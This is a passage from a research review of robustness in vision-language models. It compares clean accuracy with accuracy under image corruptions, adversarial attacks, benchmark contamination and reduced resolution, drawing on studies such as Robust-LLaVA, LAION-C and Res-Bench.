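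The rows with a missing input don't depend on a noise level, and they point to a weakness in the ordinary model's final layers. Its video encoder scores 56.53% alone, but the whole model scores only 48.15% when the sound is missing. The model loses about 8 points because its final layers use the video poorly without sound. With the penalty, the gap shrinks to about 4 points (58.61% for the video encoder and 54.27% for the whole model).

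Clean accuracy in the kitchens used for training instead fell from 77.21% to 76.88%. The drop is too small to establish that the change hurts accuracy in those kitchens, but it shows that whether clean accuracy predicts robustness can depend on which clean test a researcher chooses. The improved model would have ranked slightly lower on a leaderboard built from familiar kitchens.

Yarici and AlRegib also tested whether any general-purpose safeguard would work as well. Adding noise to the encoder outputs during training left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.96%. Dropout, which randomly switches off features, raised it to 59.45%, and the best of the four standard methods reached 60.21%. They don't report accuracy on corrupted data for these versions, so the noise-trained one may still have been more robust.

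### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the most studied way to make a model robust, and it does have a cost in clean accuracy. At each step, the training program first searches for the small change to the image that hurts the model most, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, it looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

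where x′ may differ from the original image x by at most ε in any pixel value. A common limit is ε = 4/255, or four steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which people barely notice.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders and tested them on clean images, adversarial attacks and 15 common corruptions. Two of the encoders, FARE and Sim-CLIP, come closest to a change in a single model because they are copies of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on attacked ImageNet images. Robust-LLaVA-G uses a different, much larger encoder that was adversarially trained on a huge collection of web images.

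The caption scores in the next table measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The last two columns show the share of its score that each model lost between the lowest and highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. These averages were calculated from the published figures.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, under attack | Loss under corruption, captions | Loss under corruption, VQAv2 questions |
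|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 24% | 13% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 52% | 18% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 34.6 | 49% | 18% |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 34% | 14% |

Adversarial training made CLIP much more robust to attacks but lowered its clean score. It also roughly doubled the loss under corruption in captioning. FARE, an adversarially trained CLIP, did worse than ordinary CLIP on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except JPEG compression and elastic distortion. The training therefore traded clean accuracy for adversarial robustness, but not for corruption robustness, which also got worse.

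The losses are smaller for questions than for captions, probably because the prompt can give away part of an answer but not a caption.

Robust-LLaVA-G lost a smaller share of its caption score than ordinary CLIP under five corruptions (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, glass blur, elastic distortion and JPEG compression). These losses, published by Malik and colleagues, don't fully support their statement that CLIP performed best under every corruption. The losses are also measured from the score at the lowest severity, so they leave out any harm from the mildest corruption.

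If the mildest corruption left each model at its clean score, a rough calculation would put CLIP at about 84 and Robust-LLaVA-G at about 80 under the strongest Gaussian noise. Under the strongest glass blur, CLIP would score about 52 and Robust-LLaVA-G about 57. The ranking claim would hold in one case and fail in the other, so testing it requires the actual scores at each severity.

The differences between corruptions are far larger than the averages suggest:

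| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 46% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |

At the highest severity of low contrast, the two adversarially trained models could hardly caption anything. Ordinary CLIP, which fails almost completely under adversarial attack, kept more than two-thirds of the caption score it had at the lowest severity.

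### Why protection from attacks doesn't cover fog and blur

Part of the reason is that ordinary corruptions change pixels by much more than adversarial training prepares a model for. Training with a limit of 4/255 covers changes of up to four brightness steps per pixel. In a photograph with an average brightness of 128, halving the contrast moves a pixel from 200 to 164, a change of 36 steps. People can still read the low-contrast picture easily, but the training gives no guarantee about a change nine times its limit.

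The kind of change also matters, because random noise, unlike an attack, isn't aimed at a particular model's weaknesses. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, show this by adding random noise to images just before an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA processes them. The noise had little effect on the model's performance on clean images but helped a lot on attacked ones, because it disrupted the attacker's chosen pattern. The similarity between the model's internal features for an attacked image and for the clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

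Spatial frequency probably explains some of the differences between corruptions. Compared with ordinary CLIP, Robust-LLaVA-G lost less performance under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression but much more in fog and low contrast. The noise-trained classifier that Yin and colleagues studied showed a very similar pattern. This similarity is only suggestive, because Robust-LLaVA-G's encoder and ordinary CLIP also differ in size and training data.

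FARE fits this explanation less well, since it also lost more than CLIP under noise. Malik and colleagues suggest that its further training damaged abilities that CLIP had acquired from a much larger and more varied set of images. That training lasted only two epochs (passes through the data) and was designed to keep the new features close to CLIP's original ones. Even so, FARE's clean score on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 44.1% to 33.4%.

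### How large the clean cost has to be

The clean cost of adversarial training varies so much with the method that it can't be a fixed price. In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP to work at the same image resolution as ordinary CLIP, which removes one possible reason for their lower scores. They also tested an encoder of the same size as CLIP, AdvXLCLIP-L, whose makers had used adversarial training on web images and captions from the start. These are averages over four sets of questions:

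| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE on both measures, so a model can be protected from attacks without losing as much as the 6 points FARE lost. AdvXLCLIP-L still trails ordinary CLIP by nearly 3 points on clean images. A larger encoder of the same type averaged 100.0 on clean captions, against 100.3 for CLIP, but its extra size may explain why it came so close.

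The same study has the most direct before-and-after test of adversarial training in a VLM. The team kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the connector and language model on attacked images. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, average clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed close to zero. The encoder's output for attacked images was apparently too misleading for the language model to learn anything reliable from it.

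In the model that started from AdvXLCLIP-L, training lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, from 51.9% to 49.4%, and raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 4.3 points, from 25.9% to 30.2%. Letting the encoder change during this training as well slightly improved clean performance but lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. In this case, the developer is choosing how much clean performance to trade for robustness to attack.

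Adding a second encoder can produce an even sharper trade-off. *Robust-LLaVA* reports that combining the large robust encoder with ordinary CLIP raised the clean caption score from 110.4 to 125.9, almost CLIP's own level. But it lowered the score under a moderately strong attack from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could exploit the weaker encoder. Corruption such as fog doesn't target the weaker encoder, so the combination might do well on corrupted images, but the study doesn't test this.

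### Fine-tuning for a particular task

Developers adapt models to tasks more often than they defend them against attacks. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 adaptation methods on corrupted images and text. Adapting a model with more training data, or changing more of its parameters, did not reliably make it more robust and sometimes made it less so.

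Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, was not consistently the most robust method. Adapters, which leave the original parameters unchanged, could be more robust at a similar clean accuracy. In such cases, testing only on clean inputs would not reveal the difference in robustness.

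## Whether overfitting to curated data explains the pattern

The evidence only partly supports the common suspicion that some models with high clean scores do badly on corrupted images because they have overfitted to curated data, meaning data that people or programs have selected for quality. Training on a particular kind of corruption can prevent most of the accuracy loss it causes, which suggests that lack of exposure matters. But better-selected training data usually raises accuracy on corrupted images too, and no one seems to have tested whether memorising benchmark questions makes a VLM more sensitive to corruption.

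The suspicion combines three different ideas:

- Contamination: the model saw the benchmark's questions during training, or its developers tuned it to them, so its clean score overstates its ability.
- Clean training images: the model saw too few damaged pictures to learn how to handle them.
- Fragile cues: the model learned to use fine detail, which helps on clean images but disappears under corruption.

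They predict different results:

| Explanation | New, undamaged questions | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Accuracy falls | Depends on whether the model still recalls its memorised answers |
| Clean training images | Accuracy holds | Large losses from unfamiliar damage, which shrink after training on it |
| Fragile cues | Accuracy holds | Large losses wherever detail disappears, even if the damage is familiar |

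Testing models on new undamaged questions separates contamination from the other two explanations, clean training images and reliance on fragile cues. To separate those two, a researcher could add damaged images to the training data and change nothing else, or keep the data fixed and change how much the model relies on detail.

### Memorised benchmark questions

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated two VLMs by training them on benchmark questions. They then used an image generator to redraw each picture with roughly the same layout but a different correct answer. For example, they changed the speed limit on a road sign from 35 to 45. They discarded pictures that no longer had a clear answer.

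These results cover just under 500 questions from MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image. The contaminated versions were trained on the questions for three passes, which updated only small added components.

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.0% | 78.2% |
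| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 96.0% | 63.6% |

The uncontaminated models did better on the altered pictures, which often showed the important detail more clearly than the originals. The contaminated models did much worse on them, so their high scores on the originals came largely from memorization.

This doesn't show how contamination affects accuracy under corruption, because a memorised answer that is wrong for a picture altered to change the answer is still right for a blurred or noisy one. Suppose a model would score 60% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. Its clean accuracy rises to 68%. If it can still recall those answers when the images are corrupted, its corrupted accuracy rises to 60% and the drop shrinks from 10 points to 8. If corruption prevents recall, its corrupted accuracy stays at 50% and the drop grows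 to 18 points. Contamination could therefore make a model look either more or less robust.

Some recall doesn't need the image. The contaminated LLaVA in the table scored 30.5% with no picture, compared with 19.4% before contamination, and no amount of blur would remove that gain. But when Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole language model and connector for three passes, accuracy without the picture fell to 8.7%. Testing these contaminated models on noisy and blurred copies of the memorised pictures would settle the question, but no one seems to have published that test.

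Training on a test three times is also an extreme case. When the team mixed the RealWorldQA benchmark into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on them once, the model scored 51.8% on the original questions, compared with 52.1% for the uncontaminated model. On altered pictures, it scored 50.0%, compared with 56.4%. Light contamination can therefore lower the score on altered pictures without raising the clean score.

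### Damage that web photographs don't contain

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar corruptions when most were trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on web images, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that those images already include the same kinds of corruption. They searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C.

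They therefore designed six corruptions that are unlikely to appear on the web, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic divides the picture into tiles and replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitch shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
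- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

In a statistical comparison of image features, LAION-C was at a distance of about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C at about 40, so the new corruptions do seem less familiar. Li and colleagues also point out that LAION-C is harder for models, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They set the highest corruption strength so that either people or a mid-sized vision model would do no better than guessing.

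The test has 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Nineteen people took it in a laboratory, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The overall figure in the last row is calculated from the other six.

| Model or person | Overall | Mosaic | Glitch | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
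| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| EVA-G, the best model overall | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| ViT-H, trained on web images, then ImageNet | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 88.2% |
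| ViT-H after training on these corruptions | 87.7% | 80.6% | 96.8% | 93.6% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 97.8% |

The last two rows are the most direct test of whether training on clean images explains the pattern. Training on ImageNet photographs with the six corruptions raised ViT-H's average accuracy by about 30 points, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. With the strongest vertical-line corruption, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The corrupted pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the model hadn't learned to use it before this training. The experiment doesn't show that the model became more robust in general, because it used the same corruptions for training and testing.

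The clean-accuracy ranking largely held on LAION-C, which tests unfamiliar corruptions. Across the 16 classifiers with published scores, ImageNet accuracy and LAION-C accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.96, calculated from the published table. Among the ten with more than 85% clean accuracy, it is still 0.89. If the best models did well on corrupted images only because they had seen similar corruption, they should have lost most of their lead on LAION-C. EVA-G instead beat the average person overall, although people did slightly better on mosaics.

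Models can outperform people without recognizing objects the way people do. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models then guess from what remains of the background. For example, a model could pick "boat" because it detects water. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's.

Many of the strongest classifiers were trained on web images and then fine-tuned on the curated ImageNet photographs. One of them, ViT-H, still far outperforms ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on curated data therefore didn't reduce ViT-H to ResNet-50's level, although ViT-H is also much larger. The published table doesn't include ViT-H before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much robustness the model lost in that step.

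Most VLMs use an encoder trained on web images and are then trained on selected questions and answers. Their training data therefore probably includes some blurred photographs, though these may be rare. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that a CLIP model's accuracy fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise. It gives a lack of optimisation for such corruption as "one plausible explanation", but doesn't test this by changing the training data. Low resolution may also have contributed, since the photographs are only 32 pixels wide. *BRUCE* likewise suggests, without a test, that varied image alterations and text-rich training data may help a model handle images with missing parts.

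### Changing the training data

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, showed that the choice of training images can matter more for robustness than the training method. They recovered the original web captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained the same type of network on the photographs with either those captions or the ordinary labels. At the same clean accuracy, the networks trained with captions were no more robust than those trained with labels.

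They then tried the reverse with 15 million varied photographs from Flickr. One model learned from images and captions together, as CLIP does. Another learned from the images alone, then from labels that a program assigned by searching the captions for class names. The two models scored 37.9% and 35.7% on ImageNet, and averaged 19.9% and 18.8% on naturally shifted images. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy, so the advantage came from the pictures and not from learning with language. But the study covered only natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, and deliberately left out noise and blur.

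Later comparisons do include corruption, and most of them contradict the idea that curation makes models fragile. The twelve CLIP models from Tu and colleagues in the earlier table form six pairs, each with the same design but with one model trained on more carefully selected data. In every pair, the selected data raised both general accuracy, by 3 to 10 points, and accuracy under severe corruption, by 3 to 8 points. (The "unfiltered" LAION data in some pairs had already passed a basic filter for matching captions.)

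A seventh pair, which that table left out, is the exception. It compares a convolutional model trained on two billion LAION images with one trained on a subset that had near-duplicates removed and that a program had selected for attractive appearance. General accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but corrupted accuracy fell from 35% to 33%. The clean-training-images explanation predicts this drop if the filter removed noisy and blurred photographs. However, the drop is small and comes from a single pair whose models also differ in the amount of training data.

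The effect of filtering training data can also depend on the type of image damage. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on ordinary corruptions, patterned masks and other changes that don't depend on the model. Three were CLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design but different training data. MetaCLIP's developers selected images by matching their captions to a list of concepts, and a network trained to recognise high-quality examples selected the data for DFN-2B. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

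| Training data | Mildest corruption | Strongest corruption | Faintest circle mask | Heaviest circle mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 10.4% | 51.6% | 23.2% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 8.5% | 45.5% | 18.8% | 77.3% |
| DFN-2B, 2 billion images | 6.7% | 41.6% | 15.0% | 87.7% |

The DFN-2B model degraded least under ordinary corruption but most under the heaviest mask. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the quality filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which would make this a case of overly clean training images, but they didn't check what it had removed. Their best overall result came from DINOv2, a family of models trained on only 142 million curated images. Averaged across all types of change, its largest version lost 10.3% of its initially correct answers. Heavy curation is therefore compatible with high robustness, although DINOv2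 also differs from CLIP in its training method.

The two research groups disagree about what web data contain. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger training sets helped much more with paintings and sketches than with noise and blur, which they attribute to noise and blur being largely absent from training data. Li and colleagues, however, found noisy and blurred images easily. Both could be partly right if such images exist on the web but are rare, but neither group counted them.

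*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 versions of ten image-text models at low resolution on 15 datasets. It found that the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity, and that fine-tuned models were less robust. Choosing good data for the initial training may therefore improve robustness, while fine-tuning may reduce it. The phrase "overfitting to curated data" obscures this difference.

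### Reliance on fine detail

The best evidence that models rely on fragile cues comes from training them differently on the same photographs. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet at lower or higher image resolution. They measured shape bias, which is how often a model classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin.

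Higher resolution reduced shape bias in all seven pairs. It raised clean accuracy in five and left it unchanged, after rounding, in the other two. Accuracy on photographs repainted with misleading textures fell in all seven. For one small model, shape bias fell from 0.45 to 0.33, clean accuracy rose from 83% to 85%, and accuracy on repainted photographs fell from 22% to 21%. This is a trade-off within a single design. However, repainting isn't the same as noise or blur, and the loss was at most 6 points.

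The curated photographs don't seem to cause the reliance on texture. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered one CLIP model's shape bias from 0.575 to 0.401, but shape bias fell only to 0.561 when the fine-tuning matched the same images to text, as in CLIP's original training. The training objective therefore mattered more than the data, so "overfitting to curated data" is a misleading name for this effect.

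Favouring simpler features does not reliably fix it either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted how strongly three fine-tuned CLIP models favoured simple features. For all three, the setting that worked best under nine corruptions favoured simple features less than the setting that worked best under other shifts. The paper suggests this is because corruptions affect a wide range of spatial frequencies. As in the noise-training experiments described earlier, giving up detail helps only when the corruption leaves the coarser pattern intact.

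### Image size and small text

Some losses have a simpler explanation than overfitting: the model receives too few pixels or handles a change in image size badly. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues reduced the images for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. They had removed questions that two strong models could answer without the picture, so models should gain little by ignoring the images.

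Three of the eight models cut a large picture into sub-images and process each one along with a thumbnail. Two process the whole picture at its original resolution. The drops are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Processing | 1,344 pixels | 448 pixels | 112 pixels | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Whole image | 59.9% | 53.2% | 36.2% | 23.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | 59.5% | 57.1% | 42.0% | 17.5 |
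| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Sub-images | 58.5% | 50.3% | 36.3% | 22.2 |
| Kimi-VL | Whole image | 57.3% | 51.2% | 36.9% | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 56.7% | 51.0% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | Sub-images | 55.6% | 53.3% | 40.3% | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Sub-images | 53.8% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 11.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | No dynamic resolution | 40.4% | 38.0% | 33.3% | 7.1 |

The ranking claim held in the other VLM benchmarks, but not in this one. The ranking at 1,344 pixels correlates at 0.81 with the ranking at 672 pixels, 0.43 with the ranking at 448, and roughly zero with the rankings at 224 and 112. Models with higher accuracy on large images also lost more points (correlation 0.90). The middle of the ranking is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but Qwen2.5-VL's drop is twice LLaVA-OneVision's.

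Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that processing images whole gives higher peak accuracy and splitting them into sub-images gives more stability. The table supports this only weakly, because MiniCPM-o uses sub-images but lost more than Kimi-VL, which doesn't, and the models also differ in their training data and language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* similarly conjectures that, under blur, encoders with a fixed resolution lose fine detail more readily than those that adapt to image size. It acknowledges that model size and numerical precision could also explain the difference.

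Smaller images also produce fewer visual tokens, which alone could lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL scored 44.5% on 224-pixel images and 53.2% on 448-pixel ones. Adding a blank border to the smaller images, which increases the number of tokens but adds no information, raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Enlarging them to 448 pixels with a program that fills in plausible detail raised it by 2.8 points. Most of the loss therefore came from missing detail, which the program could only partly restore.

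Missing detail can't explain every loss, because enlarging images did the most harm in the MMBench tests by Saxena and colleagues. A general lack of training on damaged images doesn't fit those results well either. It should have caused broad losses, but between 65% and 90% of the mildest settings lowered a model's score by no more than a point.

The type of question matters even more than the method of processing. In *Res-Bench*, the fitted trend for broad questions about a scene rises by about 2 points between 112 and 1,344 pixels, while the trend for reading text rises by about 46. A model whose high clean score comes from reading small print will lose more when the print becomes illegible, even if its training data were perfectly representative. A benchmark with many text-reading questions will therefore make the models that read text best look overfitted, even though their scores fell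 only because text they had read correctly became illegible.

Training on several resolutions may reduce the avoidable losses. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5-VL model on spatial questions with images of many sizes. Its average accuracy across all sizes and tasks rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and its scores varied slightly less between sizes relative to that average. But accuracy fell by 1.5 points on questions about fine detail and by 2.4 points on logical reasoning. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same questions with only large images, so the overall gain may have come from training on spatial questions rather than from the mixture of sizes.
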